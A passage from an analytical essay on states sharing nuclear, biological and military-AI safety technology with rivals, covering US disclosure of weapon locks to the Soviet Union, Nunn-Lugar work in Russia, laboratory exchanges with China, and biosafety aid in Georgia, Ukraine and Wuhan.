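McNaughton's superior, Defence Secretary McNamara, had spoken in the same town six months before. In *The No-Cities Doctrine*, McNamara (1962) proposed that in a nuclear war the United States should attack the enemy's military forces and avoid its cities. He also mentioned steps the United States could take by itself to avoid a disastrous misunderstanding. Soviet leaders had reason to welcome such steps but not the targeting proposal, because a country has a reason to fire its missiles early if its enemy is aiming at them. McNaughton's speech developed the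 idea of unilateral steps and gave a practical example.

Because a speech can miss its intended audience, the Americans also used private contacts. Officials briefed a group of American academics, who then raised the locks with Soviet colleagues at the September 1963 Pugwash conference in Dubrovnik, Yugoslavia, one of a series at which scientists from rival countries discuss weapons and disarmament. Participants attend as private individuals, so a Soviet scientist could ask how a lock worked without admitting that Soviet warheads had none, and an American professor could answer without making an offer on his government's behalf. In those years, the Soviet participants could still be expected to report to their government.

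Americans also discussed the locks directly with Soviet officials at a meeting in Chicago in 1963. Ding treats the article, the speech and these conversations as one case of sharing that lasted from 1961 to 1963.

### What the Soviet Union received

The United States gave the Soviet Union the idea of weapon locks and some unclassified summaries, which is the least demanding kind of sharing. It did not send a lock, circuit drawings, codes or instructions for fitting the device inside a warhead. Short accounts of the episode often describe it, inaccurately, as a transfer of lock technology.

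The idea had some value even without the design. A Soviet general might have argued, as Lemnitzer did, that locks would leave the troops with useless weapons if headquarters was destroyed. His political superiors could now reply that the Americans had faced the same objection and were fitting locks anyway. Soviet engineers also learned that it was worth looking for a design, which can save a lot of time.

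Soviet engineers still had to make a lock that nobody could easily bypass, which was the difficult part, and they had to do it alone. Because the Americans supplied only the principle, they could not check whether the engineers had applied it well. The Americans also had no say in where Soviet leaders kept the codes.

The American locks may have reassured Soviet leaders in another way, whether or not the Soviet Union copied them. Lemnitzer confirmed to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that West German troops already had vehicles that could launch nuclear weapons. West German access to such weapons was one of the Soviet government's greatest worries. At a meeting in January 1965, leaders of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, warned that they would take "defensive measures" if West Germany joined a proposed NATO nuclear force. A lock with an American code made it less likely that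 a German officer could start a nuclear war by himself, so the Soviet Union had an interest in knowing about it. But Soviet leaders could not inspect the locks and had to decide how far to believe what they heard.

### Whether the Soviet Union copied the locks

There is fairly good evidence that the Soviet Union later put something like locks on its nuclear weapons, but it is much less certain whether the United States influenced that decision.

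Some of the earliest evidence comes from Vladimir Tolubko, a senior officer in the Soviet missile forces. Kramer cites a front-page article that Tolubko published in the army newspaper, *Krasnaya Zvezda*, on November 19, 1963, eleven months after McNaughton's speech and two months after the Dubrovnik conference. A general writing in an official newspaper had good reason to assure readers that his missiles were under firm control, whatever the state of the equipment, so the date alone doesn't show that Tolubko was replying to the Americans.

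The date raises another problem for the American claim. American laboratories had taken up the idea at the end of 1960, and their installers did not expect to finish until 1964, even on a crash programme. If Soviet missiles already had working devices in November 1963, Soviet engineers had probably begun before McNaughton spoke. Otherwise, the article is evidence of a policy, or perhaps only of good intentions.

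Stephen Meyer, a specialist on Soviet forces at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also found signs in the 1980s that Soviet weapons had devices comparable to American locks. He wrote before Soviet and East European archives opened, when outsiders had to infer such things from scattered evidence. His work supports the view that the Soviet Union adopted locks, but it can't show who first had the idea.

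Kramer, who gives the most specific dates, writes that the Soviet Union began to put electronic devices against unauthorised use into its long-range missiles in the second half of the 1960s, and that its short-range weapons had them by the early to middle 1970s. The devices came late enough for the American conversations of 1963 to have had an effect, but Soviet engineers also had time to develop them for their own reasons.

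Kramer himself credits the Cuban crisis. In his account, Soviet leaders had worried about unauthorised use before 1962, but Pliev's request and Castro's cable showed them how easily they could lose control and convinced them that storing warheads separately was not enough. He never mentions American advice. This omission is only weak evidence against American influence, because his subject is the Warsaw Pact, he relied heavily on East European archives, and he warned that the most important documents were still in Moscow, where historians had poor access to them.

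Besides using locks, the Soviet Union made sure after Cuba that its allies had no control over nuclear weapons. East European armies had missiles and aircraft that could carry them, but Soviet troops kept the warheads, and in a war the Soviet command would have taken over the launchers too. East Germany alone had about 16 storage sites under exclusive Soviet control. Even Soviet officials could not enter the sites in Czechoslovakia unless they were directly responsible for guarding or running them. In 1965 and 1966, Romania, Czechoslovakia and Hungary asked for a share in nuclear decisions, and the Soviet Union refused.

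Kramer thinks that without the Cuban crisis, Soviet leaders might have agreed to a dual-key system, under which an ally and the Soviet Union would both have had to approve a launch. Such a system would have needed more safeguards, which could have delayed a launch that Moscow wanted to be quick. East German officers might also have hesitated to fire at West Germany. By refusing to share its weapons, the Soviet Union avoided the token custody that had first led Americans to think about locks. Its remaining use for locks was to control its own officers, the use that Holifield and Lemnitzer had liked least.

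The Soviet Union first put locks on its long-range missiles at home, which neither American advice nor the memory of Cuba explains very well. The Americans had begun with weapons stationed abroad, and the lesson Kramer draws from Cuba also applied most strongly to weapons abroad, where communications could fail. The order of installation therefore does not settle whether either one prompted the Soviet locks. Engineering may explain the order better, since small battlefield weapons are harder to lock, as the Americans had found with the Davy Crockett.

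Cuba was probably the main reason for the Soviet locks. American advice may have brought them forward a little or strengthened the case of Soviet officials who already wanted them, but nobody has shown that it did. Telling Moscow could still have been right, because it required so little of the United States that even a small chance of earlier locks would have justified it.

The fear that locks would lead to readier missiles also looks weaker in hindsight, at least in central Europe. In December 1965, the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia signed a secret treaty on increasing the "combat readiness" of missile forces. It provided for Soviet warheads to stay permanently at three sites in western Czechoslovakia. By Kramer's dates, the Soviet Union finished putting electronic locks on its short-range weapons only years later, so Soviet leaders had not waited for the locks before moving warheads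 closer to the front.

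## Nuclear security work with Russia and China after the Cold War

In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership tried to seize power. They held President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea, cut off from the equipment he would have used to authorise a nuclear launch. The coup failed within days, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union had broken up, leaving its nuclear weapons in four countries (Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan), spread over hundreds of bases and depots. American officials had given the Soviet Union little more than an idea about how to control its weapons in 1963, but after the breakup the United States paid for equipment and sent people to help install it.

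### What Congress paid for

In November 1991, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on moving, guarding and destroying Soviet weapons. The effort became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, often called Nunn-Lugar. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* reports that supporters warned of the "seizure, theft, sale or use" of nuclear weapons and feared consequences far beyond the former Soviet Union. William Perry, later Secretary of Defense, called the programme "defense by other means". Russia could not afford to do the work alone, and unsecured weapons could endanger American cities.

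Much of the early work was on moving warheads by train, because the new governments had agreed to collect them at fewer sites in Russia. The United States supplied armoured blankets to protect warheads from attack in transit ($3.1 million), made railcars safer and more secure ($21.5 million), and provided vehicles and training for accidents ($29.2 million). At the depots, it paid for fences, and later for alarms and systems to track the warheads. It also helped Russia build a store at Mayak, in the Urals, for the uranium and plutonium from dismantled weapons. The store can hold the material from 25,000 warheads and began accepting it in July 2006.

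Russia slowed the security upgrades at its depots by refusing to say how many depots needed them or to let Americans in. The two governments agreed on limited access in February 2003, and Presidents Bush and Putin agreed two years later to speed up the work. American agencies reported that they had finished most of the upgrades by the end of 2008. They did not work at operational sites, where Russia kept weapons ready for use.

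The programme also destroyed missiles, submarines and bombers. DTRA's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), from the Pentagon agency that ran it, gives these totals:

| | Soviet stock, about 1994 | Removed by May 31, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 |
| Missile silos eliminated | 831 | 498 |
| Submarine-launched missiles eliminated | 936 | 695 |
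| Missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 |
| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 |

A "deactivated" warhead was no longer deployed, but it may not have been dismantled. By the same date, the programme had paid for 616 train shipments of warheads and better security at 24 storage sites. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had no nuclear weapons left.

Official accounts give no single figure for the cost. The Congressional Research Service's figures for the Pentagon's nuclear work add up to about $4.2 billion: $2.4 billion for destroying missiles, bombers and submarines, $840 million for warhead depots, $480 million for Mayak and its containers, and $410 million for transport. The Department of Energy received another $6.4 billion between 1993 and 2014 to protect nuclear material, some of it outside Russia. *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (Woolf, 2006) put the whole effort at about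 $1.1 billion a year by 2006. The programme for destroying biological weapons facilities had its own budget and difficulties.

Helping a rival destroy a missile is much easier to justify than helping it control one. In the earlier inequality, a state that helps its rival control a weapon accepts $G$, the extra damage the weapon might do in a deliberate war. A dismantled missile can't malfunction or be fired on purpose. More than half of the early money went to destruction, so the programme is weaker evidence than its size suggests that states will help rivals control the weapons those rivals keep.

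### Why Russia ended it, and whether it freed money for new weapons

The arrangement depended on a 1992 "umbrella agreement" that gave American contractors legal protection and access to Russian sites. In October 2012, Russian officials said they would let it lapse. The Arms Control Association reported that they told the United States the agreement was "not consistent with our ideas" about how the two countries should cooperate. By then, Russia could pay for the work itself, and its officials disliked having Americans inspect military sites when Russians had no similar access in the United States.

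The agreement expired on June 17, 2013. A narrower one, signed three days earlier, continued some work on nuclear materials, but Russia's defence ministry took no part. Some current and former congressional staff saw this as the end of the programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back*, although the Obama administration called it a recalibrated extension. In late 2014, after it had annexed Crimea and relations had collapsed, Russia told the United States that it would accept no more help securing its weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. By then, Congress was also considering cutting off the funding.

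Critics in Congress had long complained that American aid let Russia spend its own money on new missiles. Whether they were right depends on what Russia would have done without the aid. If the United States spends $A$ on guarding Russian depots, and Russia would otherwise have paid a share $s$ of that, the aid frees $sA$ for other uses and buys $(1-s)A$ of security that Russia would have gone without. If $s$ is a quarter, a $100 million project frees $25 million.

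In the early 1990s, $s$ was probably close to zero. The Congressional Research Service notes that Russia had neither the money nor the political will to secure its weapons alone when it signed the agreement. The reply to the critics therefore holds for those years. It became weaker as Russia recovered, and some of the heaviest spending came late. In 2007 alone, Congress gave $152.8 million for security at the bases of Russia's missile forces. By 2013, Russia was ready to take over the work and pay for it, which suggests that some of the later aid did replace Russian money. But the aid was small compared with a Russian military budget of tens of billions of dollars a year, and the United States still got guarded warheads.

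### The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange

The United States could provide fences and railcars for Russian nuclear weapons without learning much about those weapons or revealing anything about its own. The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which the two governments agreed on in December 1994, dealt more directly with warheads. It let weapons scientists share unclassified technical information about preventing accidents and theft, and it lasted until 2007.

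One of its projects, TOBOS, developed a system for monitoring nuclear storage containers. Such a system has to detect when somebody moves or opens a container and send an alarm that an intruder can't block or fake. It also can't raise so many false alarms that the guards stop responding. Engineers learn much of how to do this from systems that have failed, and they find it hard to write down. Historians of technology call this *tacit knowledge*.

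In Ding's account, American scientists guided their Russian colleagues on TOBOS without revealing their own designs. This was easier because everything that mattered was on the outside of the container. An American engineer could look at a Russian plan and ask what would happen if the power failed, or if a guard's radio set off the sensor, without revealing anything about a warhead. Giving such guidance on a weapon lock is harder, because a useful question may reveal how the warhead's arming circuit works.

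The scientists also knew one another. In 1988, American and Soviet teams had measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. From 1992, the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia worked directly with their Russian counterparts. Both sides had designed and tested hundreds of weapons, so they could discuss safety as equals.

### China asks for locks

China asked the United States for help with permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, through Harold Agnew, who had suggested the American locks in 1960 and later directed Los Alamos. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) recounts how Agnew became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur in 1982. He went as a private citizen and brought the request back to Washington, along with rock samples for Los Alamos to analyse.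 Energy Department officials refused the request, saying that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow such help, which Agnew thought very short-sighted.

Americans made nine trips to China's nuclear weapons establishment between 1990 and 1999. On the first, in June 1990, a group of five from Los Alamos and the Energy Department saw Lop Nur and several other sites. Three of them worked in foreign intelligence, and their hosts knew it. Siegfried Hecker, then the director of Los Alamos, went in 1994 to find out whether China's nuclear material was as poorly guarded as Russia's. At a civilian institute in Beijing, he found security "lax or non-existent", though he saw none of the turmoil that had made Russia so dangerous.

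Hecker and his colleagues reported to the Energy Department that May. They thought Chinese designers had concentrated on making weapons work and had relied on careful handling to prevent accidents. The warheads apparently lacked insensitive explosive and seemed not to be *one-point safe*, meaning that a detonation starting at a single point in the explosive could produce a significant nuclear yield. They added that Russia might already have helped China with locks.

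The argument for helping looks strongest under these conditions, and Hecker's hosts said they were particularly interested in weapon safety. But American officials feared that teaching China to build a lock would also teach it to defeat American ones. The fear had some basis, since a lock is harder to defeat when an intruder doesn't know how it works. To use the knowledge, however, China would have needed to get hold of an American weapon. The knowledge would probably have done more damage if it had leaked from China to someone planning to steal one.

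Safety was also hard to separate from military improvement. Chinese scientists told Hecker that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. They carried out one of these tests on October 7, 1994, the week he visited their main laboratory. Hecker cites later research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, according to which the test demonstrated principles for a new generation of warheads that eventually let China put several on one missile. In July 1996, China claimed to have tested a device with insensitive explosive. The same test series produced warheads that were safer, smaller and lighter.

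The State Department approved exchanges between the laboratories in July 1994 but limited them to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material. A committee from six agencies oversaw them. Joint projects began in 1997, and in June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating how to guard and account for nuclear material at a civilian institute. The Americans hoped this work would build enough trust to address weapon safety later.

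### The Cox report and after

In 1999, a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. An informant had given the CIA documents in 1995 showing that China had details of the W88, a warhead for submarine missiles. The *New York Times* reported in March 1999 that the secrets had come from Los Alamos, and the laboratory fired a scientist, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, but he later pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

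That April, a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage. It agreed that China had obtained classified information by spying and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. It thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads. The panel wanted the government to assess the laboratory contacts separately, because those contacts might help with safety, command and control, and nonproliferation. Scholars at Stanford found factual errors in the Cox report and called some of its conclusions unwarranted.

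Hecker had championed the exchanges and run the laboratory at the centre of the scandal, so he isn't a neutral judge. But his account shows how much harm the accusation did in China as well. Chinese weapons scientists felt that even their own families now thought they had stolen their achievements. China broke off contact with the American laboratories. In 2004, Qian Shaojun, a senior Chinese general, said contact could resume only if an American official stated in writing that the earlier work had been legal and had benefited both countries. Linton Brooks, the official responsible for American nuclear weapons, could get agreement in Washington to the first statement but not the second.

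Civilian work recovered, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics Americans helped China improve protection at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. In January 2011, the two governments agreed to build a Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security outside Beijing. The center opened in March 2016, and its students come from across the Asia-Pacific region. Thorpe, a fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, describes its courses in detecting intruders, testing equipment and catching smugglers. Hecker believes China's weapons sites have also benefited through their contacts with the civilian institutes, but Americans lost their direct view of those sites in 1999.

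Official cooperation has since lapsed. NTI (2026) says strategic competition "derailed" it. On July 28–29, 2026, NTI and two Chinese organisations held an unofficial dialogue at the Center, one of several since 2018. The participants discussed AI in nuclear security, new kinds of reactor, and international rules. They agreed that people must remain involved wherever nuclear facilities use AI to make decisions, and that nobody should attack such facilities in war. The participants couldn't commit their governments to anything. A recent congressional report accuses the Energy Department of letting China exploit its research, which reminds Hecker of the Cox report.

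### Ding's explanation and its rivals

Ding compares the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, Russia and China in the 1990s, and later Pakistan to explain why the United States shared protective technology with some nuclear states and withheld it from others. His explanation starts with the technology's complexity. A country can share a simple device by conveying the idea behind it, as happened with the first weapon locks. Complex systems require tacit knowledge, which engineers pass on by working together. Engineers will do this, and their governments will let them, only after the engineers have built trust over years.

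This explains well the form the help took. By the time Agnew took China's request to Washington, the principle of a coded lock had been public for two decades. China presumably wanted to know how to make a good one, and a general description would have helped little with that.

However, Hecker's dates fit poorly with the role Ding gives to trust. Los Alamos hosted Chinese scientists in 1978, and Americans were inside Lop Nur in 1982. The laboratories' direct work with Russia began only in 1992, two years before the warhead exchange. If years of contact were enough, China should have received help first. Ding can reply that visits and lectures build less trust than joint work such as the 1988 measurements. He might also say that governments, as well as their scientists, have to trust each other. But if "trust" means that both governments approve of the exchange, it doesn't separately explain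 why they allowed it.

The Soviet collapse, rather than tacit knowledge, explains some of the difference between Russia and China. Russia had thousands of badly guarded warheads and, for a while, hardly seemed an enemy, while China was stable and had a small arsenal. The collapse is surely the main reason Congress paid for railcars and depots. It explains less about the exchange between weapons scientists, which continued until 2007, long after the emergency had passed. It can't explain the disclosure of 1963, which came when the Soviet Union was strong and hostile.

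The United States and Russia set up the warhead exchange while the Nonproliferation Treaty was in force, so the treaty's absence in 1963 is not enough to explain that earlier case. The treaty forbids giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping states without them to make them. China already had nuclear weapons, and a lock is not a weapon, so the officials who refused Agnew were relying on a doubtful reading of the treaty. American secrecy law was a more serious obstacle because it restricts what anyone may reveal about weapon design. The government worked within those limits with Russia by keeping the exchange unclassified, and it could have tried the same with China.

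Domestic politics best explains how the Chinese exchanges ended. It can't explain the refusal in the 1980s or the narrow terms of 1994, both of which came before the Cox committee existed. Officials were already worried about Chinese spying and about China's links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. These worries would have made sharing difficult even if locks had been simple. There are too few cases, and Russia and China differed in too many ways, to tell how much each cause contributed.

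If Ding is right about tacit knowledge, sharing complex safety technology carries a risk that sharing an idea does not, because people who work together for years also learn how the other side organises research, checks its computer models and trains its staff. Hecker thinks China was always more interested in this knowledge than in particular secrets. China's weapons laboratory later rebuilt itself largely on the American model, though he attributes that mostly to published work and to scientists who had studied in the West. Refusing to cooperate did not prevent the rebuilding, but it deprived the United States of most of its insight into the Chinese programme, while Russian weapons institutes kept working with China on weapons science.

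### Thieves and terrorists

In Schelling's game, each side fears that the other's forces will attack it by mistake. Most of the nuclear security work in Russia addressed a different fear, that a third party would get a weapon or the material to make one. Unpaid guards might sell plutonium, and the buyer might use it against Russia or the United States. Russia had reason to worry too. In November 1995, Chechen separatists left a container of radioactive caesium in a Moscow park and told a television crew where to find it.

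Fear of third parties was the reason for the depot fences, the Mayak store and much of the work on trains. It was also why the United States and its partners paid weapons scientists not to sell their skills abroad. In 1992, the United States, Russia, Japan and the European Union founded a centre in Moscow that awarded grants worth $836.5 million and supported more than 70,000 people. Some of the money for scientists was poorly spent. In a separate American scheme, only about a third of the funds had reached the Russian institutes by 1999.

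The case for work on preventing accidents was different, because an unsafe Chinese warhead most endangered Chinese people, and the danger did not involve theft or terrorism. This reasoning is much closer to the original argument for sharing locks, but this part of the work with China never began.

Both governments also have to recognise the third party as a threat. Hecker's Chinese colleagues first told him that nuclear terrorism was a foreign problem. It took him several visits to persuade them otherwise, though the approaching Olympics helped. By 2014, nuclear terrorism was the main subject of a six-year programme between Stanford and Chinese weapons experts, described in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023). The participants avoided most disputes over technology by concentrating on how an attack might unfold and what a defence would need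 to do, and left each country to build its own equipment.

A common enemy makes cooperation easier to defend at home. A senator can vote to keep plutonium from terrorists without explaining why the United States should want Russian or Chinese missiles to work as their commanders intend. In China, the work against theft and terrorism resumed after the Cox report, while the proposed work on weapon safety did not. But a common enemy is not always enough to sustain cooperation. Russia stopped accepting help in 2014, when thieves were still a danger to both countries. A government may also gladly pay for a better fence around its rival's depot and still not want to improve the missiles that the rival keeps ready to fire, so much of the record after 1991 supports a weaker claim than the claim that a state benefits when its adversary's weapons are controllable.

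## Helping other states run safe biological laboratories

A contagious pathogen released in a laboratory accident can make people in other countries ill. An unsafe warhead in a Chinese depot mainly endangers China, but a virus that escapes from a Chinese laboratory can quickly reach Europe through air travel. Partly for this reason, the United States and France have helped other states, including Russia and China, run their laboratories more safely.

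### Anthrax in 1979 and influenza in 1977

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory to the edge of the city, and livestock had died farther along the same line. The line matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak, which contaminated meat would not explain.

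Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons organisation Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in the exhaust system. He thought hundreds of thousands of people might have died if the wind had blown towards the city. His figure seems high, because Meselson and colleagues estimated that less than a gram of spores escaped. The Soviet military did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened, and Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* suggests that these authorities might have saved more lives if they had known. But the government could not explain the accident without admitting to a weapons programme it had renounced by treaty in 1972.

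Anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person, so the outbreak stayed near Sverdlovsk. But according to the National Security Archive, reports of the accident damaged American–Soviet relations, which were already getting worse.

Influenza spreads much more easily. The H1N1 type disappeared from humans in 1957, then reappeared in north-eastern China in May 1977, reached the Soviet Union and spread worldwide. Influenza viruses mutate as they spread, but this one was almost identical to strains from 1950, which suggests that it had been frozen in the intervening years. *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences* considers a laboratory accident or a live-vaccine trial the most likely source. In such a trial, researchers give volunteers a weakened virus, which may then spread to other people. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* points out that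 many samples from the outbreak were sensitive to temperature, a trait of weakened vaccine strains. In April 1976, experts meeting at the World Health Organization had urged extreme caution with live vaccines made from another H1N1 strain, because several investigators were planning to test them, according to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*.

*The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus* disagrees, calling the strain's origin unknown. It argues that any laboratory responsible would have admitted it by now, and that one of the virus's genes resembled a strain from 1947. The lack of an admission is weak evidence, since Moscow denied the Sverdlovsk release for 13 years. The genetic evidence is stronger, although such a mixture of genes could also have arisen in a laboratory.

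Nobody knows which country the virus escaped from, if it did escape. The illness was mostly mild, and estimates of the deaths vary widely. China and the Soviet Union together had less than a third of the world's people, so most of the infections probably occurred elsewhere. A government that bears only part of the harm from its laboratories' accidents has too little reason to spend money on preventing them, so other governments have a reason to contribute.

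### What the help consists of

Most of the help is routine. Trainers teach laboratory staff to put on and remove protective suits, handle needles and infected animals, and disinfect waste, often practising with harmless microbes first. Engineers install ventilation that keeps the air pressure inside the laboratory lower than outside, so air leaks in through any gap and leaves only through fine filters. Staff count every vial in the freezers and record who removes one, since otherwise they might never notice a theft. Inspectors test the filters and alarms and check that people follow the rules.

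The strictest precautions apply at biosafety level 4, for pathogens such as Ebola. Staff there usually wear sealed suits with their own air supply and shower in disinfectant on the way out. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious disease if inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. The Pentagon's programme also helps countries detect and report outbreaks. It has more than 30 partner nations, according to DTRA (2023), the agency that runs it.

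### The former Soviet institutes

Russia and several of its neighbours inherited Biopreparat's institutes, with their pathogen collections and badly paid scientists. The biological branch of the Nunn-Lugar programme began by dismantling this complex, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Biological Security Engagement in Ukraine*. In Kazakhstan, it took apart the Stepnogorsk anthrax factory, which the Soviet Union had built after the Sverdlovsk accident to take over production. In 2002, an American-led team decontaminated pits of anthrax spores on an island in the Aral Sea.

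DTRA's *Biological Threat Reduction Engagement with the Russian Federation, 1996-2013* (2022) covers the Pentagon's work with Russia, which lasted from 1996 to 2013. Other American agencies had begun paying former weapons scientists for civilian research in 1994. This research had cost about $20 million by 1999, and the government planned to spend about $220 million on an expanded effort over the next five years.

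Congress's auditors warned in 2000 that American funding could preserve Russia's weapons institutes and keep their scientists' skills up to date. The Americans had no good way to check, because they could visit many of the civilian institutes but Russia kept its military laboratories closed, including the one at Sverdlovsk. Accidents also continued despite the collaboration. In 2004, a researcher at Vector, a Siberian institute that had worked with Americans, died after pricking herself with a needle that carried Ebola.

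### Georgia, Ukraine and the charge of secret weapons work

The United States spent more than $100 million on a national laboratory near Tbilisi, Georgia. The laboratory, named after Senator Lugar, opened in 2011. It gave Georgia a secure place to keep its dangerous pathogens and did much of the country's early testing for Covid-19.

Ukraine signed an agreement with the Pentagon in August 2005. By March 2022, the United States had invested about $200 million there, according to Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation. The money supported 46 laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites and paid for better security around pathogen collections. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency also gave Ukraine's defence ministry three mobile diagnostic laboratories. These figures do not measure how many escapes the work prevented. One Ukrainian facility still had safety and security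 deficiencies in 2019, especially in rooms where staff handled *Brucella* bacteria, according to a declassified American intelligence file quoted in NTD's *US Funded More Than 40 Biolabs in Ukraine, Declassified Documents Show*.

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia accused the United States of developing biological weapons in these laboratories and called an emergency meeting of the UN Security Council on March 11. According to the Congressional Research Service, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Council that the United Nations was "not aware" of any such programme in Ukraine. She was more worried about fighting near public health facilities. The World Health Organization had advised Ukraine to destroy its most dangerous pathogens in case shelling released them. That November, Russia asked the Council to set up an investigation, and only China voted with it.

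The charge was false, but Russia could support it with true statements. The Pentagon had paid for the work, some of the laboratories held dangerous pathogens, and the Ukrainian military had received some of the equipment. A civilian health ministry would have been a less suspicious-looking donor, but the Pentagon ran the programme because it had grown out of dismantling weapons. Allowing outside inspections helped only a little. In 2018, after Russia made similar accusations about the Lugar laboratory in Georgia, Georgia let experts from 17 countries inspect it. They found nothing to support the accusations, but Russia kept making them.

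The suspicion later spread to the donor's own government. In June 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, released files on American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries (RFE/RL, *US Releases Taxpayer-Funded Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*). *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'* (Raymond, 2026) rejected her claims about Ukraine. A government considering safety aid to a rival now has to expect that a later administration may present it as a scandal.

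### The laboratory in Wuhan

China decided to build a level 4 laboratory after the SARS epidemic of 2003. Chinese scientists went to France to persuade experts to build it, according to the Indian news site ThePrint, and the two governments signed an agreement in October 2004. China clearly needed help, since SARS had escaped from a Beijing laboratory that spring and infected nine people, one of whom died.

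The new building, at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, copied a French laboratory in Lyon. It cost about $44 million. China finished it in 2015 and opened it about two years later. The French news site Mediapart reports that some people in France doubted from the start whether their country could vouch for a laboratory whose operating rules might differ from those elsewhere and whose staff might lack training. President Chirac approved the project anyway.

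The laboratory's future staff trained in France, the United States and Australia while it was being built. But in notes published by Senator Ron Johnson's office, an American official who visited the finished laboratory wrote that the French laboratory that had helped to build it did not provide technical training for running it. Both accounts may be right if France trained the future managers early and offered little once the laboratory opened. The official also wrote that the University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston had trained some of the staff and that the institute would probably welcome more American help. In January 2018, the American embassy in Beijing reported that the laboratory had a serious shortage of trained technicians.

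Help with the level 4 laboratory did not give France or the United States any say over the rest of the institute, where researchers did their coronavirus experiments in level 2 and level 3 laboratories. The United States paid about $600,000 towards some of this research between 2014 and 2019, through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York organisation. The US health department later asked for the laboratory records, did not get them, and in 2023 barred the institute from federal funding for ten years. Scientists and governments still disagree about whether the Covid-19 virus came from a laboratory or from animals, so nobody can say whether better training in Wuhan would have prevented the pandemic.

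Even successful training can raise the total risk. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 dangerous experiments a year, each with a one in 10,000 chance of releasing a pathogen, so that the yearly chance of a release is about 1 per cent. If training halves the chance per experiment but gives the staff the confidence and permits to run 300, the yearly chance rises to about 1.5 per cent. (Owners of safer weapons may respond in the same way.) The donor can reduce this problem by teaching tasks that every laboratory must perform, such as diagnosing patients, but a technician who can safely grow a virus for a diagnostic test can also grow it for a riskier experiment.

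### American restrictions since May 2025

President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* on May 5, 2025. It criticised the Biden administration for approving research funding for China and other countries where the United States could see little of the work. The order told agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, in "countries of concern" such as China and in any country with inadequate oversight. It also told them to end other life-science funding in those countries if the research could reasonably threaten health or security.

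The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026, goes further. It prohibits federal funding for any life-science research in a country of concern, however harmless the subject, and its definition of research includes building or renovating level 3 and level 4 laboratories. The United States therefore apparently could not help build another laboratory like the one in Wuhan, even by paying only for the ventilation.

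Before funding research in other foreign countries, agencies must make sure that the institution meets American safety and security standards. Read literally, this could stop the United States from paying to bring a bad laboratory up to those standards, although the same policy mentions improving laboratory safety worldwide. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told the news service CIDRAP that the policy was a step towards making other countries meet American standards (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Some laboratories may improve to qualify for grants, but those that most need help are the least likely to manage it alone.

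The policy gave agencies until November 17, 2026, to issue guidance and draw up a new list of countries, institutions and people of concern. The NIH, the main American funder of medical research, had worked from an earlier list of North Korea, Iran, Russia, China, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela. That list did not include Ukraine or Georgia, and it applied only to certain high-risk experiments. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), research that the agency suspended in 2025 stays suspended until the agency sets its own requirements.

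### How military AI compares

Laboratory safety practices are taught openly. The World Health Organization first published its biosafety manual in 1983, and anyone may read it. An enemy gains little from knowing that a laboratory's filter needs replacing. Safety practices for military AI are only partly open. Researchers publish general methods for testing image classifiers, but a navy keeps its test results secret because a list of the scenes its patrol vessels' systems misidentify would show an enemy how to fool them.

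Biosafety is also a civilian profession, so a safety officer in Tbilisi can attend the same conferences as one in Texas and call her afterwards. Military AI mostly lacks such a profession because the engineers who test weapon software usually hold security clearances and are not allowed to discuss their work with foreigners. The closest equivalents are engineers who certify aircraft software or test driverless cars, who could talk more freely with their foreign counterparts.

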